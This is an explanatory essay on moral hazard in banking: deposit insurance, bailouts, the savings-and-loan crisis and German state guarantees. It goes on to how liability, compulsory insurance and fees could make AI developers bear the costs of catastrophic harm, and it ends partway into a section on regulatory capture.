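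The Kansas City Fed's *A method for estimating the price of stablecoin insurance* explains that the formula relies on the value and volatility of the underlying assets. Outsiders can't easily observe either for a bank's loans. Until 1993, American deposit insurance premiums did not depend on a bank's risk. If the premium stays low while risk rises, a bank has a reason to grow as well as to take more risk. *How do government guarantees affect deposit supply*, a paper on the FDIC's website, uses Merton's model to show that riskier banks will seek more insured deposits and pay higher interest to get them. Savers who compare only interest rates will then move their money towards the riskiest banks.

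### Too big to fail

Deposit insurance doesn't cover most of the money that large depositors and bondholders have in a bank, so they should still watch the bank closely. They have less reason to do so if they expect the state to rescue it. Economists call this expected rescue an implicit guarantee when no law requires it.

The 1984 rescue of Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest American bank, gave creditors a strong reason to expect other rescues. The bank had grown quickly through risky energy loans, funded largely with uninsured money that creditors could withdraw at short notice. When they withdrew it in May 1984, the FDIC guaranteed all the bank's depositors and general creditors, and joined a group of other banks in putting in new capital. *Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*, a speech by the FDIC's departing chairman, notes that many people consider Continental the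 first bank that was "too big to fail".

A government can't easily convince creditors that it won't rescue a large bank. Before a failure, it wants them to believe this because the belief makes them careful. After a large bank has failed, though, a rescue often costs less than the damage the failure would do to other banks and to businesses that need loans. Creditors can predict this change of mind, so they discount the government's earlier warning.

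In 2008 the authorities kept the largest banks open with emergency aid. According to the FDIC speech, this protected their shareholders and creditors from losses, although Citigroup's shareholders still lost most of their money when its share price collapsed. Nearly 500 other banks failed between 2008 and 2013. Most were small, and their shareholders usually lost everything. But one of them, Washington Mutual, had $300 billion in assets, so size made a rescue more likely, though not certain.

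The economists Hett and Schmidt looked for signs that creditors had stopped monitoring the firms they lent to. Bad news that lowers a firm's share price should also affect the price of its debt if creditors expect to share the losses, but should hardly affect it if they expect a rescue. They found that this response weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed that September. The change was greatest at investment banks and large financial institutions, and they found nothing comparable at non-financial firms. Within a month of Lehman's failure, the government had announced enormous support for the rest of the industry, which may explain why creditors' belief in rescues grew stronger.

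The guarantee can also cover creditors the government meant to exclude. About 90% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured when it failed in March 2023. The FDIC at first planned to give uninsured depositors access to only part of their money. This alarmed depositors at other regional banks, who began withdrawing their money. Within a weekend, the authorities decided to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their investment, but customers who had left large sums in a badly run bank kept all of their deposits.

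In *Silicon Rhymes with Savings and Loan (and It’s a Ratchet)*, the law professor Anna Gelpern explains that officials keep making this choice because the harm from moral hazard comes later, and few of them will risk an immediate collapse to improve future incentives. She concludes that creditors can now presume a guarantee on all deposits in American banks, whatever officials say.

### Why banks may prefer to fail together

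A bank can make its own rescue more likely by taking the same risks as other banks. Farhi and Tirole (2012) model this problem in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*. Banks in the model choose how much to rely on short-term debt to fund long-term investments. This debt lets them invest more, but if a shock comes, they may be unable to borrow again when the debt falls due.

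The government can help struggling banks by lowering interest rates, but low rates affect the whole economy. They take money from savers, let other firms finance bad projects, and encourage banks to borrow too much again. Some of these harms are about the same whether the policy saves one bank or fifty, so the government acts only when enough banks are in trouble.

Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Suppose a rescue costs the public 50, however many banks it saves, and each bank failure costs the public 20. The government will let one or two banks fail but rescue three or more. Nine banks have already bet on property, and a tenth can bet on property or shipping, with the same odds and profits. If the tenth bank bets on shipping and only shipping collapses, the government will let it fail, but if it bets on property and property collapses, the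 government will rescue all ten. The tenth bank therefore chooses property, although the public would be safer if it chose shipping.

This reverses the standard result in finance that investors value a firm more highly if it does well when others do badly. It also weakens the case for the popular proposal to break up banks that are too big to fail. In the model, splitting a large bank into ten small ones achieves nothing, because the ten can still make the same bet. Farhi and Tirole instead favour limits on short-term debt, or rules that make banks hold assets they can sell quickly. They also want supervisors to watch the risk of the whole banking system, since each bank may look reasonable on its own.

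Option prices from 2007 to 2009 are consistent with a collective guarantee. Insurance against a crash of the whole American financial sector became unusually cheap compared with insurance against crashes at individual banks, as one would expect if investors thought the state would rescue the sector but might let a single bank fail. Similar mortgage investments at many banks are weaker evidence, because banks may have copied one another's mistakes. Farhi and Tirole allow for this possibility. If some banks misjudge the risk and borrow too much, a rescue becomes more likely, which gives better-informed banks a reason to follow them.

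### Gambling with other people's deposits

The American savings-and-loan crisis shows what can happen when owners have almost nothing left to lose. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and made long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, the thrifts had to pay savers more, but their existing mortgages still earned the old rates. Many soon owed depositors more than their assets were worth.

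An owner in that position has a stronger reason to gamble than the owners of the bank in the earlier example. Suppose a thrift owes depositors 90 and its assets are worth 85. A safe project that returns 88 leaves the owners with nothing. A gamble that returns 110 or 40 with equal odds averages only 75, but it gives the owners 20 half the time. They will prefer the gamble even though it raises the insurer's average loss from 2 to 25.

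Congress made such gambles easier. In 1980 it began to remove limits on the interest banks and thrifts could pay depositors, and in 1982 it let thrifts expand into commercial property and other lending they knew little about. Regulators also let thrifts count items with no real value as capital, which kept insolvent ones open. Many "gambled for resurrection", in the FDIC speech's phrase, by growing fast and taking risks in the hope of earning their way back to solvency, and insured depositors had no reason to stop supplying the money. The thrifts' investments included wind farms, junk bonds and Nevada brothels, according to Gelpern.

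About 1,300 thrifts, almost a third of the industry, failed between 1980 and 1994, costing taxpayers $132 billion according to the FDIC speech. Rising interest rates had ruined many thrifts before they started gambling, and fraud and weak supervision added to the losses, so moral hazard can't account for all of the damage. Federally insured thrifts also had much the same protection, so there is no obvious comparison group.

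### What changed when German banks lost their guarantees

Germany provides a better test, because one group of banks lost a state guarantee while their competitors' position stayed the same. Local governments owned the country's savings banks and guaranteed their debts. Private banks complained that this was an unfair subsidy, and in July 2001 Germany and the European Union agreed to end the guarantee. Savings banks could still issue guaranteed debt during a four-year transition, provided that it fell due by the end of 2015. The decision did not follow a banking crisis, so researchers could separate its effects from those of a crisis more easily than usual.

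Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, studied 452 savings banks and about 88,000 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. They measured each customer's risk with a Z-score, an index of accounting ratios that is higher for safer firms. After the decision, the average customer's score rose by 7.7% and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The banks also raised the margin over the risk-free rate that they charged their remaining customers by 0.88 percentage points. This last figure is less certain than the other two because another version of the paper gives 0.46 percentage points.

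A recession in 2002 and 2003 might have made every bank more cautious, so Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks. They used a different Z-score, which measures how far a bank is from insolvency. By this measure the savings banks became safer and the others became riskier, and the two groups ended at about the same level. Savings banks that had lent to the riskiest customers before 2001 also changed the most, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged risky lending.

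Lower risk is not always better, since some of the businesses that lost credit may have deserved to keep it. It is also unclear how much creditors' pressure drove the change. In the weeks around the announcement, the extra interest that investors required on savings banks' bonds rose only slightly, from 45 to 51 basis points above the risk-free rate, and these banks relied mainly on deposits that still had other protection.

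The same decision had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that German states and savings banks owned together. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found no significant difference between the Landesbanken's corporate lending and that of other banks before July 2001. Afterwards the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers and charged them lower interest rates. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken that expected their credit ratings to fall most.

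Fischer and colleagues explain this by franchise value, the value of a bank's future profits. In the first example, the owners of a bank with equity of 10 preferred the risky project by 20 to 15. Suppose they will also earn future profits worth 20 if the bank survives. The safe project is now worth 35 to them and the risky one only 30, because they would lose those profits if the bank failed. A state guarantee raises a bank's future profits by letting it borrow cheaply. If losing the guarantee cuts future profits from 20 to 4, the owners prefer the risky project again, by 22 to 19.

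The Landesbanken could also keep issuing guaranteed bonds until July 2005, and they issued many. During those years, their creditors had little reason to watch them more closely, while the banks' expected profits had already fallen. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transitions. But the savings banks had the same four-year transition and became safer, so the transition alone can't explain why the Landesbanken didn't. The Landesbanken depended more on bonds, and they remained large and state-owned, so creditors could still expect a rescue.

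### Do banks take more risk when they expect a rescue?

Measuring how expected rescues affect risk is difficult because every bank that needs a rescue is already in trouble. A simple comparison would show that rescued banks had taken more risk even if the prospect of rescue had influenced none of them. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) uses regional politics in Germany to address this problem. Rescues there were less common around state elections, for example, presumably because voters disliked them. If elections affect a bank's lending only by changing its chance of rescue, researchers can use them to isolate the effect of that chance.

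Dam and Koetter's 2011 working paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, covers all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. It counts only rescues paid for by the banking industry's own insurance funds, so it tests the effect of protection by other banks rather than by taxpayers. Dam and Koetter first estimated each bank's chance of being rescued if it got into trouble, using politics, past rescues in the same state and the bank's finances. They then tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue were more likely to get into trouble.

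In the published version of Dam and Koetter's study, raising a bank's expectation of rescue from low to high, a change of two standard deviations, increased its yearly probability of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. The estimate depends on politics affecting risk only through expectations of rescue, which is open to doubt. Fischer and colleagues cite research showing that government-owned banks lend more in election years, and local politicians often sat on the boards of German savings banks. Dam and Koetter got similar results with several other measures of risk, but not with banks' core capital.

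The working paper also tested whether supervisors could weaken the effect. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, weakened it, and penalties helped somewhat, but warnings did not. Owners may gain on average from a gamble whose losses the insurer covers, but a manager who expects to lose the job over it has a reason to refuse.

### Rescues that are worth the risk, and honest mistakes

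A rescue can be right even if it encourages more risk later. If a careless smoker's house catches fire, the fire brigade puts it out because the neighbours' houses may burn too. The United States lost almost nine million jobs in the financial crisis that began in 2008, despite the rescues. Fischer and colleagues report wide agreement that governments and central banks prevented something much worse by intervening. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but the panic after Lehman's failure gives that view some support.

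Deposit insurance doesn't always lead to reckless banking. From the end of the Second World War to 1979, an average of fewer than five American banks and thrifts failed each year, although deposit insurance was in force throughout. The FDIC speech attributes much of this to laws that restricted competition, such as limits on the interest banks could pay. Those laws gave banks steady profits that they did not want to lose, although savers earned low interest as a result. The sensible response to moral hazard is therefore usually to keep some protection but attach conditions, such as more capital, premiums that rise with risk, and supervisors who can remove managers.

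Another objection is that many bankers in 2008 did not behave like people who expected others to pay for their losses. James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns, sold his shares in March 2008 for about $61 million, down from nearly $1 billion a year earlier. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that bank chief executives had generally not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and had lost heavily. They also found that banks whose chief executives had more at stake did no better than others. This suggests that many chief executives believed their investments were safe.

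Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues at Harvard answered that the executives had collected a good deal before the crash. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. The executives' losses therefore don't prove that they had no reason to gamble, though they would surely have sold more shares if they had known the crash was coming.

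Error probably explains much of what the bankers did, but not why others lent to them so cheaply. At the end of 2007, the five largest American investment banks had borrowed so much that, by one measure, their assets were more than 40 times their equity. A 2.5% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out the owners' stake. Lenders who expected to bear any further losses would have had good reason to charge more or refuse to lend, even if the bankers were sincere.

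## Do AI developers bear the cost of the harm they could cause, and could insurance make them?

Limited liability protects an AI company's owners just as it protects a bank's, even when the company's model harms strangers. A bank's creditors can charge a higher interest rate or refuse to lend, but the strangers had no such choice before they were harmed. They can sue afterwards, but they can't recover more than the company can pay.

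### A company can lose no more than it has

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard analysis. Let x be the cost of a company's care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, H the harm, and A the company's assets. Society does best if the company minimises the cost of care plus the average harm:

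x + p(x) × H

But the company can't pay out more than it owns, so it minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. A person with $30,000, in Shavell's example, treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

Suppose a developer with assets of $10 billion could cause harm of $100 billion, and a precaution costing $0.5 billion would cut the chance of that harm over the next year from 2% to 1%. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $1 billion, which is twice its cost. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss falls only from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion, and it skips the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $50 billion to lose.

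Limited assets also affect which projects a company takes on. Shavell imagines a utility with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. If the utility had to pay for all of that damage, it might not build the plant.

Insurance can raise the amount the developer has at stake. Suppose the law makes the developer buy $50 billion of cover, which pays out before the company's own money does. A fair premium is $1 billion at a 2% chance of disaster and $0.5 billion at 1%. The precaution now saves the developer $0.5 billion in premiums and $0.1 billion of its own average loss, a total of $0.6 billion, so the developer takes it.

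This works only if the insurer can observe the precaution and lowers the premium for it. Otherwise the precaution is again worth only $0.1 billion. Insurance can even make a company less careful. If the harm were $40 billion, the insurer would pay for all of it, so a developer whose premium didn't depend on its care would gain nothing from the precaution. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they can't. He also warned that compulsory cover may shut out companies that do worthwhile work but have few assets.

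The developer would not voluntarily buy cover for the full $100 billion, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Evidence from other industries supports the theory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites several studies of environmental harm, including one by Judson Boomhower on oil and gas producers in Texas. After the state required producers to put up financial security against the damage they might leave behind, small producers did less environmental harm, and some left the business.

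### How much could the leading developers pay?

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could have paid. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask their investors for the money, and might have been refused. Trout concluded, to his surprise, that developers' inability to pay damages ("judgment-proofness") was not the industry's main problem.

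Some of the companies he doubted have since become much richer. At its reported valuation of nearly $2 trillion, Anthropic could raise nearly $20 billion by selling 1% of its shares. But that valuation depends on expected profits, which a disaster would reduce just when victims needed to be paid. Anthropic has also made large commitments to buy computing, so its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever money was left. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are usually paid before both.

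The $20 billion test measures what insurers could pay, though, and a disaster could cost far more. Even most of the largest developers would struggle to pay $500 billion. Trout's conclusion therefore holds for accidents that insurers could cover, but much less for the catastrophes that worry people most.

Trout points out that Shavell's model also counts only a company's current assets and ignores the future profits it could lose. If the accident in the example would also destroy $50 billion of future profits, the precaution is worth $0.6 billion to the owners even without insurance. Future profits restrain banks in the same way. A developer that is losing to its rivals has few future profits to protect, so, like an insolvent savings and loan association, it may do better to gamble. Trout suspects that many start-ups fear falling behind a rival more than they fear a rare accident.

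### No insured depositors, but perhaps a rescue

Unlike banks, AI companies have no insured depositors. Their shareholders and lenders can lose everything, so they have good reason to watch how the company spends its money. They have much less reason to care about harm to strangers that exceeds what the company could pay. In the example, the public in effect gives the developer free insurance for the $90 billion it couldn't pay, whereas banks pay the FDIC for their guarantee. At a 2% chance of disaster, a fair premium would be $1.8 billion a year.

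Taxpayers may also bear part of the loss. Economists use the term charity hazard for the carelessness that comes from expecting public help after a disaster. This help can take forms other than a bailout. Trout notes that the companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill relied on federal emergency services and money, even if they eventually paid the government back.

In November 2025, a dispute broke out over whether AI companies expected something like a bank rescue. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's investments in data centres. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her as proposing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". She withdrew the remark the same night, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's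 *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

The next day Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI". In a post quoted in ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*, he said the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials had confirmed the administration had no plans for a backstop.

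In a letter of 18 November published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that OpenAI had already asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and to use the Defense Production Act to provide grants or loan guarantees. She suspected that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until a rescue became unavoidable. A loan guarantee gives lenders more reason than a tax credit does to stop monitoring the borrower, because the guarantee pays only if the borrower defaults, while the credit pays the company whether or not its investment succeeds.

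*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) rejects the comparison with banks because companies fail all the time in Silicon Valley. Albergotti and Sacks are probably right about any single developer. A bank's failure can start runs on other banks, but if an AI developer failed, another company could buy its data centres and keep its models running.

But Sacks's argument does not cover several developers failing at once. They have all spent heavily on similar equipment in the hope of similar demand, so a collapse in that demand would hurt them together. In Farhi and Tirole's model, this is when the government gives in and rescues everyone. As with banks, officials who rule out a rescue in advance may still agree to one later. The stakes have risen since the dispute, because companies have committed to spend more and the government now works with Anthropic on network defence.

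A rescue seems more likely after a financial collapse than after an accident that killed people. Trout thinks a serious accident might bring a regulatory backlash instead, and that developers who expect a backlash have less reason to count on a bailout. The "backstop" dispute concerned only the financing of data centres, and nobody had proposed that taxpayers pay for the harm that models do.

### What if the builders would die too?

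Trout thinks Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because they care about more than the money their companies could lose. Several leading developers have said that AI could kill everyone, which would include them and their families. A defender of private control can argue that the risk to their own lives gives developers a stronger reason to be careful than any fine would.

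Their own deaths, however, are a tiny share of the harm. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everybody. Its builder's risk of dying from it is lower than an average 40-year-old American man's chance of dying within a year, but the expected number of deaths worldwide is about 8 million. The builder bears about one eight-billionth of the harm but may collect a large share of the profit and most of the fame. People take greater risks for smaller rewards. For example, about one in 100 of those who climb above base camp on Everest die there.

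Competition weakens the builder's fear further, because someone who expects a rival to build the same model anyway gains little safety by stopping. Builders' estimates of the danger also differ. If ten companies make honest estimates and any of them can release a model, its release depends on the company with the lowest estimate. This problem would arise even if every builder cared only about the public good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named it the unilateralist's curse, and Trout applies it to AI.

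Most of the accidents people worry about would not threaten the developers. An AI agent that shut down a distant power grid could do $100 billion of harm without putting anyone at the company in danger.

### What lawsuits can do

Liability is appealing because it makes a company's costs rise with the risk it creates. In its comments to a panel advising California, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI adds that liability lets developers choose their own precautions, and they often know which ones are cheapest. A developer and its customers can agree in a contract on who will pay for which harms, but strangers have no contract with the developer, so the law has to decide who pays when they are harmed.

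Under current American law, courts decide most of these cases under negligence, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell found that negligence can give a judgment-proof company the stronger incentive. Suppose a court considers the precaution in the example to be reasonable care. A developer that takes it then owes nothing, so it avoids its whole average loss instead of half. The precaution pays for itself once the developer has $25 billion at stake, compared with $50 billion under strict liability.

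This advantage disappears if nobody knows what reasonable care is. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Trout explains that victims must show that the developer failed to adopt a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A new technology has few such precautions, so a developer that skips a promising but untested measure may owe nothing. Trout adds that courts usually judge care by an industry's normal practice, which gives the industry a reason to keep its standards low. He prefers strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes.

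Under strict liability, victims must still prove who caused the harm. Suppose they have only a one in ten chance of proving it was the developer and winning in court. A developer with $100 billion then gains no more from the precaution than a developer with $10 billion that always loses in court. Proof is especially difficult if a criminal used the model, if several companies' agents were involved, or if the harm built up slowly.

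The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The added damages would reflect the risk of that catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion and a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The disaster adds $100 million to the average harm, but no company could pay for a disaster that large. If a court adds $10 billion to the award whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's average cost rises by the same $100 million.

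Weil's proposal would have a company pay punitive damages it can afford, in place of damages for a disaster that it couldn't. Setting the award requires estimating the chance of a disaster that never happened, and a small error in that estimate changes the award enormously. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the right award is $100 billion, which many developers couldn't pay either. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victims' losses will seldom be constitutional. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, but states including California and New York don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages. The proposal would therefore probably need new legislation.

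### What compulsory insurance could change

An insurer has to pay if the developer causes harm, so it has a reason to inspect the developer and demand better safeguards. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, favors insurers over auditors whom developers choose and pay. The developer pays the insurer too, and an insurer eager for business may overlook problems. But an insurer has more to lose than an auditor from approving a dangerous model, because it could have to pay for the harm, while the auditor may lose only a client.

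According to Trout, whether this pressure outweighs the carelessness that insurance encourages depends mainly on how lawmakers write the requirement. He compares two versions.

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophes |
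| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers may not leave out the specified catastrophes |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with strong credit ratings, and no such subsidiaries |

Large companies often own a subsidiary, known as a captive, that insures only them. If a captive could satisfy a law requiring insurance, Google would in effect pay premiums to itself, and nobody outside the company would check its safeguards.

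Enough cover for the strong version would be hard to find. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. He expects them to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. He therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers don't. A single specialised insurer could also fund safety research without competitors benefiting for free.

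Even this version would put little more of the developer's money at stake. In the example, $2 billion of cover raises the value of the precaution to the developer from $0.1 billion to $0.12 billion, and $20 billion, which Trout considers the limit of commercial insurance, raises it to $0.3 billion. The developer would need $40 billion of cover before the precaution was worth its cost. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from what insurers do besides adjusting the premium, such as inspecting a company or refusing to cover it without certain safeguards.

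Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. American car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags, and some cyber insurers won't cover a company unless its staff use more than a password to log in. But Trout also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about a breach secret. This protected the customer from lawsuits but made it harder for others to learn from the attack. An Institute for Law & AI post by an employee of an AI insurer raises the same concern about the young AI insurance market.

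### Risks that insurers avoid

Insurers usually set prices by looking at past losses, but frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe they could learn from. Cyber insurance gives some reason for hope. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, well below the 40% to 60% that Trout considers typical. He concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even uncertain ones, but do badly with those they have not imagined. However, cyber insurance was an easier test because policies excluded or limited many of the worst losses. The record also shows only that insurers charged enough overall, not that they could tell careful companies from careless ones, which they would need to do to give companies a reason to be careful.

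AI is also hard to insure because the losses may all come at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 houses in different towns, each with a 1% chance of fire each year, expects about ten fires a year and rarely sees 25. If it covers 1,000 businesses that use the same AI model, and the model has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year, it also expects an average of ten claims a year. But in most years it will have none, and in a bad year it may have 1,000. It must therefore hold far more money in reserve or refuse most of the customers.

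Many insurers have begun to refuse to cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Older policies tend to exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which is mainly about businesses that use AI, attributes the retreat to information asymmetry, since insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. According to CSIS, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

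If the law allowed only insured companies to develop frontier models but didn't require anyone to insure them, insurers could stop the industry by refusing to sell. Some people would welcome that result, but Trout would not, and insurers would be stopping the industry without any legislature having decided to do so.

### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

Private insurers were also unwilling to cover the full risk of American nuclear power in the 1950s. They would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor, while a 1957 government study estimated that a very bad accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, required operators to buy the private cover and promised another $500 million from the government. It also capped liability at the combined $560 million, less than a tenth of the damage in the study's worst case.

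In 1975 Congress replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool. Today each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although the act commits Congress to consider further compensation. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

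The scheme gives victims a clear route to compensation. The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident, and after a severe accident the operator gives up most of its legal defences. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. But $16 billion is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima accident at over 13 trillion yen, which was then well over $100 billion.

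It is less certain that nuclear insurance makes operators more careful. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges safer ones less. But the Three Mile Island accident happened while its policies were in force. The operators' pool collects money only after an accident, and Trout points out that operators did not start to police one another until one had happened.

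A similar pool could give AI developers more cover than commercial insurers would. Six developers could promise $50 billion between them if each agreed to pay up to $8.3 billion. But the company that caused the accident would pay only a sixth of the payout. In the earlier example, it would have about $18 billion at stake, including its own $10 billion, so the precaution would be worth $0.18 billion to the company, which would still skip it. The pool would help victims more than it improved safety unless its members could inspect one another and expel or penalise a careless one.

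### Should the state charge for the rest?

Trout (2024) proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort for losses that neither developers nor insurers could cover. In return, developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, and part of the money would fund safety research. No insurance could compensate anyone for human extinction, so for that risk the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous activity.

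In the example, a fee equal to the average harm beyond the developer's own $10 billion would be $1.8 billion without the precaution and $0.9 billion with it. Taking the precaution would save the developer $0.9 billion in fees and $0.1 billion of its own average loss. Its total saving of $1 billion would equal society's gain.

Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is easier to measure than safety, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same training run, so the fee would discourage large runs without rewarding precautions. To reward precautions, officials would have to judge how much each safeguard reduces the danger, and an agency that could do that could also require the most valuable safeguards.

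## How does an industry come to control its regulator?

Companies have a reason to try to influence an agency that can charge them fees or order safeguards. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that the regulated industry usually obtains the regulation and benefits from it most. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy with votes, campaign money and jobs. Economists had previously tended to assume that governments regulate mainly to correct market failures.

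### Small groups with a lot to gain

Suppose a rule gives five firms $200 million each and costs 100 million people $15 each. The firms gain $1 billion and the public loses $1.5 billion, a net loss of $500 million. If a campaign for the rule costs $50 million, one firm could pay for all of it and still gain $150 million.

The public could match that campaign with 50 cents from each person. But one person's 50 cents will not change the result, and anyone who keeps it will still save $15 if others defeat the rule, so only the firms have a reason to lobby. Most people will never hear of the rule anyway, because finding out what it would cost them takes more than $15 worth of their time.

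Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler thought industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Firms often prefer entry barriers to subsidies because they would have to share a subsidy with newcomers.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that American states in the 1930s set stricter weight limits for trucks where railroad hauls were short, where trucks competed most with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Stigler also found that larger occupations tended to obtain state licensing earlier, but licensing may have come first where customers most needed protection.

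Stigler's theory also left a puzzle, since politicians who sell regulation to industry rarely give it everything it wants. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, explained this by supposing that a politician chooses the rule that produces the largest majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from the rule, f is the chance that a beneficiary supports the politician, and h is the chance that anyone else opposes them. Each extra dollar of benefit wins less support than the last, and each extra dollar of cost provokes more opposition, so the politician gives the industry less than its maximum profit.

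Suppose one company runs coaches from a town to the capital. Each trip costs it $20 per passenger, and it sells 100,000 tickets a year minus 1,000 for every dollar of the fare. Its profit is highest at a fare of $60, when it sells 40,000 tickets and earns $1.6 million. At $55 it would sell 45,000 tickets and earn $1.575 million. The cut would cost the company $25,000 and save its existing passengers $200,000. A politician who wants support from both the company and its passengers will make the cut. Peltzman concluded that even an industry that gets all the benefits of regulation earns less than it would from a well-run private cartel.

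Until 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and controlled their fares. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) cited considerable evidence that the board had kept out new competitors and allowed domestic fares as much as 50% to 100% higher than they would otherwise have been. Yet the airlines' profits were not consistently high. This fits Peltzman's theory, but another common explanation is that airlines, unable to compete on price, added flights and improved service instead, which used up much of the extra revenue.

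In 1978 Congress passed a law to phase out these controls, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which an industry fully controls its regulator. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes an account by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk in which the industries had captured the agencies, but politicians used public hearings to call the regulators to account. Capture can therefore be reversed even after decades.

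### When the agency knows something the lawmakers don't

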